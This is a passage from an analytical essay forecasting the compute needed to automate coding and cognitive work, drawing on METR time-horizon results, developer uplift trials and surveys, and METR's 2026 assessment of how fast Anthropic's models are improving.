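METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with length from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's, on all twelve measures they tried.

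Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and for the strongest AIs their curves nearly coincide with the standard ones. But their result undermines the idea that every doubling takes the same amount of compute. Models of the GPT-4 era crossed a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, so the historical average mixes some doublings that took very little compute with others that took more. Of the eight doublings to a one-year horizon, only about two fall within the range of their data, which ends at tasks of about 30 hours. They warn that the difficulty curve could be unusually flat or steep beyond that.

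In the same study, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve, the figure would be about 60%. So at its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Independent slips at each step therefore can't be the whole explanation for its failures.

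### Why twice the horizon is not twice the automation

The METR author warns against inferring the degree of automation from the time-horizon chart. Suppose an engineer has to step in ten times a week when an AI gets stuck, for an hour each time. If the AI's horizon doubles, the engineer might have to step in only five times. But the AI will fail in more complicated ways and further into larger projects, so each intervention might take an hour and a half. The engineer would then spend seven and a half hours a week helping the AI instead of ten, a saving of a quarter.

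Some work also needs far more than 80% reliability. The METR author gives 98% or more for tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and no one can yet measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. The meaning of a three-year horizon is also unclear. It could describe an AI that finishes a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that finishes it entirely alone. METR's original tasks can't distinguish between the two because they involve no exchanges with a human.

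Records from inside the AI companies suggest that models' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If an Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon on a company's actual projects, a factor of 33 adds about five doublings and raises the compute requirement from 4 × 10^31 to about 2 × 10^33. However, Kokotajlo chose one year with METR's scale in mind, so it may already allow for part of this gap. Naam also found, and this is harder to adjust for, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. This would mean that real work needs more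 compute per doubling as well as more doublings.

### Coding as a lower bound

A reasonable range for the Automated Coder requirement is 10^31 to 10^34 effective FLOP, with a best guess of a few times 10^32, based on recent and older estimates of the compute needed per doubling of the time horizon and an adjustment for real work. Full automation includes coding, so it can't require less compute than this. It may require much more, because programming is one of the fields that, as Epoch AI notes, laboratories have deliberately targeted.

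Horizons in other fields give a rough idea of how much higher the requirement would be than for coding. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve viewing a screen and operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models were poor at processing images. Closing that gap would take five to seven doublings, which at 0.32 OOMs each would add about two OOMs to the coding requirement, though models have become much better at operating computers since those tests.

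Other kinds of work may have no time horizon to extrapolate. When OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether the models succeeded. Mertens and colleagues found that task length was a poor predictor of success across a wide range of text-based tasks. If a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, we can't estimate the compute needed to automate it by counting doublings of the time horizon.

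The estimate based on the automation share was 10^32.5 to 10^33 for all cognitive work, assuming a gap of four orders of magnitude. The best guess for coding alone is at the bottom of that range, so the full requirement is probably above 10^33 unless other cognitive work is hardly any harder than programming.

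## Estimating the requirement from how much AI speeds up workers

Forecasters who use time horizons have to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and reasonable guesses run from a month to many years. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, makes that guess somewhat easier. If AI did nearly all of a company's coding, people would produce an enormous amount of software in the few hours they still spent on it. Forecasters can estimate how large uplift would be at that point and how quickly it is growing.

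Suppose that before AI a worker spent a share *s* of their hours on tasks that a model can now do without taking up any human time, and that the worker does everything else at the old speed. A job of 100 hours now takes 100 × (1 − *s*) hours, so the uplift *U* is

*U* = 1 / (1 − *s*), or *s* = 1 − 1/*U*

An uplift of 2x requires automating 50% of the work, 4x requires 75%, and 20x requires 95%. Automating the first 10% raises uplift only to 1.11x, while going from 85% to 95% triples it, from 6.7x to 20x.

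If AI can readily do 15% to 45% of AI research, as estimated above, the formula allows an uplift of 1.2x to 1.8x. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x, which would require AI to readily do 75% of the research. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the formula leaves something out, and both are probably true.

### Why uplift and automation share come apart

A person who hands a task to an AI still has to describe it, wait for the result and check it. METR (2026) points out that nobody can convert time horizons into a speed-up without measuring these costs. If delegated tasks still take people a fraction *c* of the time they used to, the formula becomes

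*U* = 1 / (1 − *s* × (1 − *c*))

If AI does the tasks that took up 80% of a worker's time, and prompting and checking take no time, uplift is 5x. If prompting and checking take 40% of the time those tasks used to take, uplift falls to 1.9x. At that overhead, even an AI that did every task would give only 2.5x. Uplift of 20x requires overhead of 5% or less. For code, the overhead may be large. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests.

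Checking the AI's work makes uplift smaller than the automation share suggests, but AI can also speed up tasks that it can't do alone. A model that halved the time for every task but could finish none unaided would give an uplift of 2x with an automation share of zero. This kind of help probably accounts for a large part of the uplift that people report.

People also change what they work on. METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose a programmer used to build four features a week, at ten hours each. With AI, a feature takes eight hours, and a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours takes one hour. The programmer now builds four features and eight dashboards in the same 40-hour week.

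- On the old tasks, uplift is 40/32, or 1.25x.
- On the new mix of tasks, it is 5x, because the week's work would have taken 200 hours without AI.
- In value, it is 1.4x if each dashboard is worth as much as two hours of the programmer's old work.

The automation share weights tasks by their value before AI, so it should be calculated from the uplift on old tasks. Surveys and records of AI use usually measure something closer to the 5x figure.

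### Trials and a natural experiment

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Models have improved so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, and people could easily still misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

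METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, or uplifts of 1.2x and 1.04x. Neither estimate is clearly different from no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

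METR thinks these estimates are too low and calls them very weak evidence about the size of the effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

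This kind of selection can hide most of the speedup. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's work 1.1 times as fast and the other half four times as fast. The true overall speedup is 1.7x, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI barely helps with, the trial will measure 1.1x. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

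If people won't work without AI, an experimenter can compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x over the older model rather than over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. The task suits AI unusually well because a computer can time each version of the script and show at once whether a change helped.

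Fable 5 made much less visible difference on real projects. A US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes merged (accepted into a project) within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also looked at six upgrades to other Claude models. Developers who switched got 2.4% more changes merged per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

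The title of Hua's paper is stronger than this evidence supports. In a sample of the changes, the developers who submitted them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their changes merged beforehand, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. The weekly count has more room to grow, but it counts a one-line fix the same as a new feature and doesn't show how many hours of human work went into either. It is still some evidence against a large jump in output from each new model.

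### Transcripts, code and surveys

METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI speeds up work from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results, and METR divided that by the time the staff had spent. Anthropic uses a similar method on its customers' conversations. METR's estimates for individual staff members ranged from 1.5x to 13x, and the person with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once.

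METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and some of the work was of little value. In a small sample of one staff member's work, about 47% of the estimated time was for tasks they wouldn't have done without AI.

The transcripts also leave out everything people do without the agent. In METR's example, someone codes for four hours with a fourfold speed-up and spends another four hours in meetings. The day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall uplift is 2.5x. But this calculation uses the person's current split of time, with AI. If they used to split the day evenly between coding and meetings, and still need both in the same proportions, the uplift is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6x.

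The amount of code people produce gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, a rise in code output by a factor *M* then gives

*U* = *M*^β

If researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.8x. Kwa shows that this estimate changes little across a wide range of assumptions about how far code can substitute for other research work. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as the formula 1/(1 − *s*) implies, code output could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code adds little.

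Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as human code that does the same thing, and AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to roughly 2x. These estimates are for individual researchers. A laboratory's overall pace also depends on its compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's overall pace at roughly twice the earlier rate.

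Surveys usually give higher figures than trials. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x. On one version of the question, respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such estimates had been.

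The 4x from Anthropic is the geometric mean of answers about Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it isn't clear what Anthropic meant by productivity. Taken literally, 4x would mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast. If that were true, the post argues, powerful AI would probably arrive much sooner.

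Part of the difference between 1.04x and 4x is probably real, because Anthropic's staff used a stronger model than the developers in METR's trial and could run many agents in parallel. Most of the rest probably comes from biases in opposite directions. The trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Survey respondents probably think mainly of the tasks they use AI for, count extra work of little value, and may mistake saved effort for saved time. For programmers at leading AI companies in mid-2026, an uplift of 1.5x to 3x seems reasonable.

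### Extrapolating to an Automated Coder

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use uplift to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. They assume that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. This is the extra work done because of AI, and it is zero when AI gives no help. If it doubles every *d* months, the wait until uplift goes from *U* to a required level *U\** is

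months = *d* × log₂((*U\** − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a five-month doubling time for the extra work (uplift minus one), and an uplift of 20x when an Automated Coder exists. The extra work has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028. At five-month intervals, uplift would be 2x, 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x, and the share of coding done by AI under the simple formula would be 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%.

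Multiplying the wait by the growth rate of effective compute gives the additional compute needed. Growth of 12x a year is 0.09 OOMs a month, so each doubling of (uplift − 1) takes 0.45 OOMs and the full 21-month rise takes 1.9 OOMs. If the best models reach 10^29 effective FLOP in December 2026, they were at roughly 5 × 10^28 in August, and the requirement is about 4 × 10^30. As with time horizons, faster growth in compute raises the requirement but doesn't change the date. If effective compute has grown 50x a year since late 2024 and continues to, the best models were already at about 7 × 10^29 in August. Another 21 months would add three OOMs, for a requirement of about 7 × 10^32.

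The table below changes one input at a time, with compute growing 12x a year throughout.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of an Automated Coder | Requirement in effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Current uplift is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Current uplift is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 | 4 × 10^31 |
| Current uplift is 4x | 13 | September 2027 | 7 × 10^29 |
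| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 | 10^30 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 30 | February 2029 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Doubling takes 20 months | 85 | September 2033 | 2 × 10^36 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 | 8 × 10^30 |
| Automated Coder needs 100x | 33 | May 2029 | 4 × 10^31 |

Raising the required uplift fivefold adds only a year to the estimate. Changes in the current uplift affect the estimate most when that uplift is small. A current uplift of 1.04x rather than 1.2x also adds about a year, although the results of METR's second trial could not reliably distinguish the two.

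The doubling time has the largest effect, and the evidence for it is poor. The uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further to five months, in deference to colleagues who think progress is slower. But the surveys aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, according to the AI Futures Project, while the 4x was a geometric mean. Small errors in the early figure also matter a great deal. If it had been 1.5x, the surveys would show 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

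Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by the staff would not distort the trend unless it had grown over time. This is right if they always overstate the extra work by the same factor, but the exaggeration may well have grown as people began to use AI for more low-value tasks. METR's survey gives a slower trend. A rise from 1.3x to 2x in a year means that the extra work doubled about every seven months, and the respondents' forecast of 2.5x for the following year implies a doubling time of about 20 months. The respondents did a wider range of technical work and were estimating value, so the survey may understate the trend for coding at AI companies.

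A reader of the forecast raised the deeper objection that no level of uplift by itself proves a company could do without its engineers. If AI did 95% of the coding and could do none of the rest, people working with it would be 20 times as fast, but without them the company would finish nothing. The full AI Futures Model deals with this by assuming a smooth spread of task difficulty, so that AI can do the last coding tasks soon after the others. It then puts uplift at 32x when the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple version because AI could also finish some tasks in less efficient ways than people do. If a few tasks are much harder than the rest, uplift will level off for a while, and the extrapolation will underestimate the requirement.

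Lifland and colleagues are somewhat reassured that Kokotajlo reached similar dates using uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements, since the same person guessed the inputs to all three, and the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their overall medians in August still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

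### How much time does more training compute save?

The extrapolated effect of compute is based on two trends over time. Experiments that give people models of different sizes can measure this effect more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. The translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. The gains were much larger for less skilled translators.

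Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Ten times more training compute cut the time per task by about 6%, but the p-value of 0.31 implies a 95% interval from roughly 6% more time to 16% less. More compute and better algorithms together had a clearer effect, cutting time by 8% for each year of progress. The reduction was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but 4.8%, and not clearly different from zero, for tasks that needed several steps with other software.

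These slopes are far too shallow to match the Automated Coder forecast. Going from a 2x to a 20x speedup means cutting the time per task by a further 90%. At 8% a year, that would take 28 years. At 6% per tenfold increase in training compute, it would take more than 35 OOMs, and even at the translators' slope it would take about 18. The three-parameter extrapolation, by contrast, requires 1.9 OOMs of effective compute.

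METR's pilot gives a much steeper slope. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 about four months apart. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it would have grown by 0.36 OOMs in that time. If every 0.36 OOMs made people 1.8 times as fast, a tenfold rise in uplift would take only 1.4 OOMs. But Fable 5 belongs to a more capable tier than the Opus models, so the true difference in effective compute may be larger. If it was a full OOM, the tenfold rise would take 3.9 OOMs.

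The contrast is probably due mainly to how people used the models. Merali's participants worked through a chat window, with limited tools, on tasks of about 26 minutes. They had to read, edit and submit everything themselves, so a better model could save them only part of that time. On the analysis and writing tasks, each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade of the models' unaided work by half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. The people who used them got about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the best models made the work worse.

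Merali measured how slowly *c* in the formula falls when people stay involved in every task. Most of the uplift in the Automated Coder forecast has to come from a rise in *s*, as people hand over whole tasks. The shallow slopes are therefore weak evidence that automation needs vast amounts of compute. They are better evidence that a stronger model adds little until people change how they work. Under the definition of "readily automate", organisations have a year to make that change.

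For an Automated Coder, uplift suggests a requirement of 10^30 to 3 × 10^32 effective FLOP, with a best guess of about 10^31. This is a little above what Kokotajlo's inputs imply, because the doubling time could easily be longer than five months and a few hard tasks could keep uplift low. The estimate from time horizons was a few times 10^32, more than an OOM higher, mainly because it allows that each doubling of the horizon may again take as much compute as it did before 2025. Uplift doesn't yet give a separate figure for all cognitive work, because that would need repeated measurements in many occupations and nearly all existing measurements come from programmers.

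## What a laboratory's overall pace of progress adds

A laboratory's pace of progress is how fast its models improve, as a multiple of an earlier rate. It depends on both people and chips. Researchers can work much faster without this pace rising much, because experiments still have to wait for chips. A faster pace means models will cross the remaining gap to full automation sooner. It can also suggest that AI already does more of the research than direct measurements show.

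Only the second point bears on the full-automation requirement. Suppose the requirement is 10^32.5 effective FLOP and today's best models are at 10^29. If effective compute grows by 1.08 OOMs a year, crossing the gap takes 3.2 years. Doubling the pace cuts this to 1.6 years but doesn't change the requirement. A larger supply of chips could double the pace too, and a forecaster would learn nothing from that about which tasks AI can do. But if the pace doubled because AI took over much of the research, less of the automation curve is left than forecasters thought.

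### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

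METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not comparable with those that Epoch AI publishes, because too few results link the added benchmarks to the public ones.

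According to the website Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A few recent models have a large effect on this ratio. Anthropic estimated a ratio of about 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has used only internally.

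The interval covers only statistical error. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic trailed its competitors in 2025 and has since been catching up, because copying known methods is easier than finding new ones. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, the measured rate of earlier progress is too high and 1.4x is too low. METR judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

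METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have helped most in determining what caused the acceleration. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

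### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported themselves

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than 2x. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

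Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

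Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with speeding up the laboratory's progress. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

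These remarks do not show that Google's best models are improving faster than before. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a laboratory can release variants more often without improving its best model faster. AI might also be doing a lot of research at Google, but only enough to keep progress on its old trend as new ideas get harder to find. An executive's general remark is much weaker evidence than benchmark scores measured over time, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's doubling is typical of the industry.

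### From pace to labour

To work out how much research AI is doing, a forecaster first has to exclude any acceleration with other causes. If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8) as fast. Members of the AI Futures Project used the same figure when they revised their forecasts after the assessment.

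AI must be speeding up the researchers by more than 1.7x, because they also need compute to test their ideas. A common way to model this is

*P* = *L*^α × *E*^(1 − α)

*P* is the pace of research. *L* is effective labour, the factor by which everyone would have to work faster without AI to get as much done as they now do with it. *E* is the compute available for experiments, relative to its old trend, and α measures how much labour matters compared with compute. If experiment compute has stayed on trend, *E* is 1 and

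*L* = *P*^(1/α)

With α at 0.5, a pace of 1.7x requires 1.7², or 2.9x, effective labour.

This assumes that all progress comes from research, but some comes from training larger models. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which AI researchers can't speed up by working faster. For the overall pace to reach 1.7x, algorithms then have to improve (1.7 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.05 times as fast. Redwood Research's best guess for α is 0.55, but it finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labour needed in each case and the share of work this would imply under the earlier formula *s* = 1 − 1/*U*, with *L* in place of *U*.

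| α | Labour needed if research drives all progress | Implied share | Labour needed if research drives two-thirds | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.9x | 83% | 11x | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2.9x | 65% | 4.2x | 76% |
| 0.55 | 2.6x | 62% | 3.7x | 73% |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 53% | 2.8x | 64% |

Nobody has measured α well, and forecasters disagree widely about it. In the spring, when Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x, the company estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times that uplift, or roughly 40x. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, this implies an α of 0.25. Redwood Research thinks about 5.3x would be enough, and understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8x. On the same assumption, these imply α values of 0.55 and 0.44. Anthropic may not have meant its survey figure as a measure of effective labour. If it did, and α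 is 0.25, then a 1.7x pace due to AI would require 18x effective labour. AI seems unlikely to have helped that much in October, so a low α would be a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Cotra's figure is higher than most in the table. Starting from a full doubling, Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, which requires 4x to 9x labour with α at 0.5, and then raises this to perhaps 10x because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort needed for further gains. A laboratory whose algorithms used to improve threefold a year, and have improved 2.05 times as fast for the past year, is half an OOM ahead of its old trend. Each further gain then takes 1.4 times as much research effort as it would have on the old trend. With α at 0.5, supplying that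 effort takes twice the labour, which raises the table's 4.2x to 8.4x.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which Cotra takes as support for the 10x. This agreement is weak evidence, since such self-reports have often been far too high and Cotra describes the 10x as very uncertain. The range of 1.5x to 3x for programmers at leading companies in mid-2026 is a better check. With Redwood Research's numbers, it would raise a laboratory's pace by only 1.2x to 1.6x. AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic is therefore probably somewhat below 1.7x, unless Anthropic's researchers get more help than that range implies, which is possible because they have had stronger models since then.

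### From labour to a share of the work

The implied shares in the table are much higher than the 26% of research work that Claude led at Anthropic in August. The figures are consistent because the formula also counts the hours AI saves on tasks that people still do. According to Globaia, AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work by then. Suppose the tasks Claude led used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, the tasks it collaborates on used to take another 64%, and the last 10% take as long as before. The researchers would reach an overall speedup of 2.9x if they did the collaborative tasks 2.6 times as fast, and 4.2x if they did them 4.6 times as fast.

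A 10x uplift would be impossible in this example, because the last tenth of the work would take all the time available. Cotra's figure therefore requires AI to speed up nearly everything Anthropic's researchers do, including choosing projects and deciding how to allocate compute. In Epoch AI's ratings of research tasks, AI gives people only modest help with these decisions.

So even if AI is behind a 1.7x pace, the share of AI research that models can do could be far below 65%. The 1.7x pace is good evidence against the bottom of the 15% to 45% range estimated earlier, because with a share of only 15%, people would need enormous help with the tasks they still do themselves. A share of 30% to 45% fits better. This evidence is weaker because the pace itself is uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.4x and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast, which needs only 1.7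 times as much labour with α at 0.5. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to saving 42% of the researchers' old hours, and the share that AI does by itself could be well below 30%.

### Other possible causes of the faster pace

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. However, a single unusually large training run could still have lifted one generation of models without changing the trend. Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme who point out that a one-time jump fits the data just as well as a process in which each gain speeds up the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the public models alone could look like a single step at Mythos, but thinks the newer internal models rule this out. Two or three more generations of models would help settle the question, because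 after a one-time jump, scores should go back to rising about 15 points a year.

Extra compute for experiments could also produce a faster pace. In the formula above, *E* matters as much as *L* when α is 0.5, so experiment compute at 2.9 times its old trend would raise the pace by 1.7x with no help from AI. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how much compute its researchers used for experiments each quarter and how much it used for the final training runs.

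New staff could have a similar effect, but only in very large numbers. Ten new researchers add less than one researcher who works ten times as fast, because the ten have to coordinate and often wait for one another's results. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. METR had access to headcount records, which would show whether hiring rose above its old trend in 2025.

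New training methods are harder to rule out as the cause, because they have nearly doubled the pace before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and AI was doing very little research then. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new doubling comes on top of the earlier one, but a second round of gains from reinforcement learning could have caused it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that such gains would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the compute budget. Separate figures for each stage of training would help show whether AI is speeding up research in general. If it is, pretraining efficiency should also have improved faster, and so should models' performance on work that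 computers can't check.

Tuning to benchmarks could also raise the index without making models much more useful. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are its own, and models score near the maximum on many of them, which makes differences between the best models hard to measure. An outside group could test for tuning by giving old and new Claude models tasks that Anthropic has never seen. If the new models' lead is much smaller on those tasks than on the index, part of the 1.9x comes from tuning.

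The timing also fits poorly with the view that AI is the main cause. The slope changed in October 2025, but Claude led only 1% of Anthropic's research work in March 2026, and its share did not pass 10% until May. If AI assistance drives the pace, the pace should have climbed steeply during 2026 as AI took over more work. The public estimate fits one straight line to the whole period, so it can't show whether this happened. METR's explanation is that other causes started the acceleration and AI now sustains it. This requires the other causes to have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. That coincidence may have happened, and the redacted evidence may show it, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

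An experiment would answer the question more directly than any of these records. A laboratory could give randomly chosen research teams last year's model for two months, then compare the training compute saved by their discoveries with that saved by the other teams' discoveries. This would put a company in a close race at a disadvantage, which is probably why no company has announced such a test.

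### The effect on the requirement

A forecaster who thought that models could do 30% of AI research might reasonably raise this to 40% because of METR's assessment. If the automation gap is four OOMs, this increase lowers the compute requirement for AI research by half an OOM, from 10^32.5 to 10^32 effective FLOP. The requirement for all cognitive work should fall by less, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company, Anthropic, which builds tools for its own researchers first. A faster pace there is very weak evidence of how much of a nurse's or a lawyer's work AI can do.

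These figures keep today's models at 10^29, which assumes effective compute has grown at a steady 12x a year since late 2024. If progress has been 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and index points correspond to a fixed number of OOMs, the best models are now 0.5 to 1.1 OOMs above 10^29. The compute requirement inferred from their capabilities rises by the same amount, to between 10^32.5 and 10^33.1 for AI research. The remaining gap is three OOMs either way, half an OOM less than before the assessment.

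## Estimating the width of the remaining gap

We can infer the compute needed for full automation from the share of work that models can do today only if we know the width of the automation gap. Before models did much paid work, forecasters had to estimate the gap using evidence from brains, benchmarks and board games. Now they can also compare successive generations of models to see how quickly the share rises with compute. For cognitive work as a whole, models are close enough to 20% that the automation gap and the remaining gap are nearly the same.

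### Where the four OOMs came from

The *Takeoff speeds report* draws on eight kinds of evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The full-automation requirement | At most 12 OOMs | 5 |
| What models could do in 2022 | At most about 9 | 3 |
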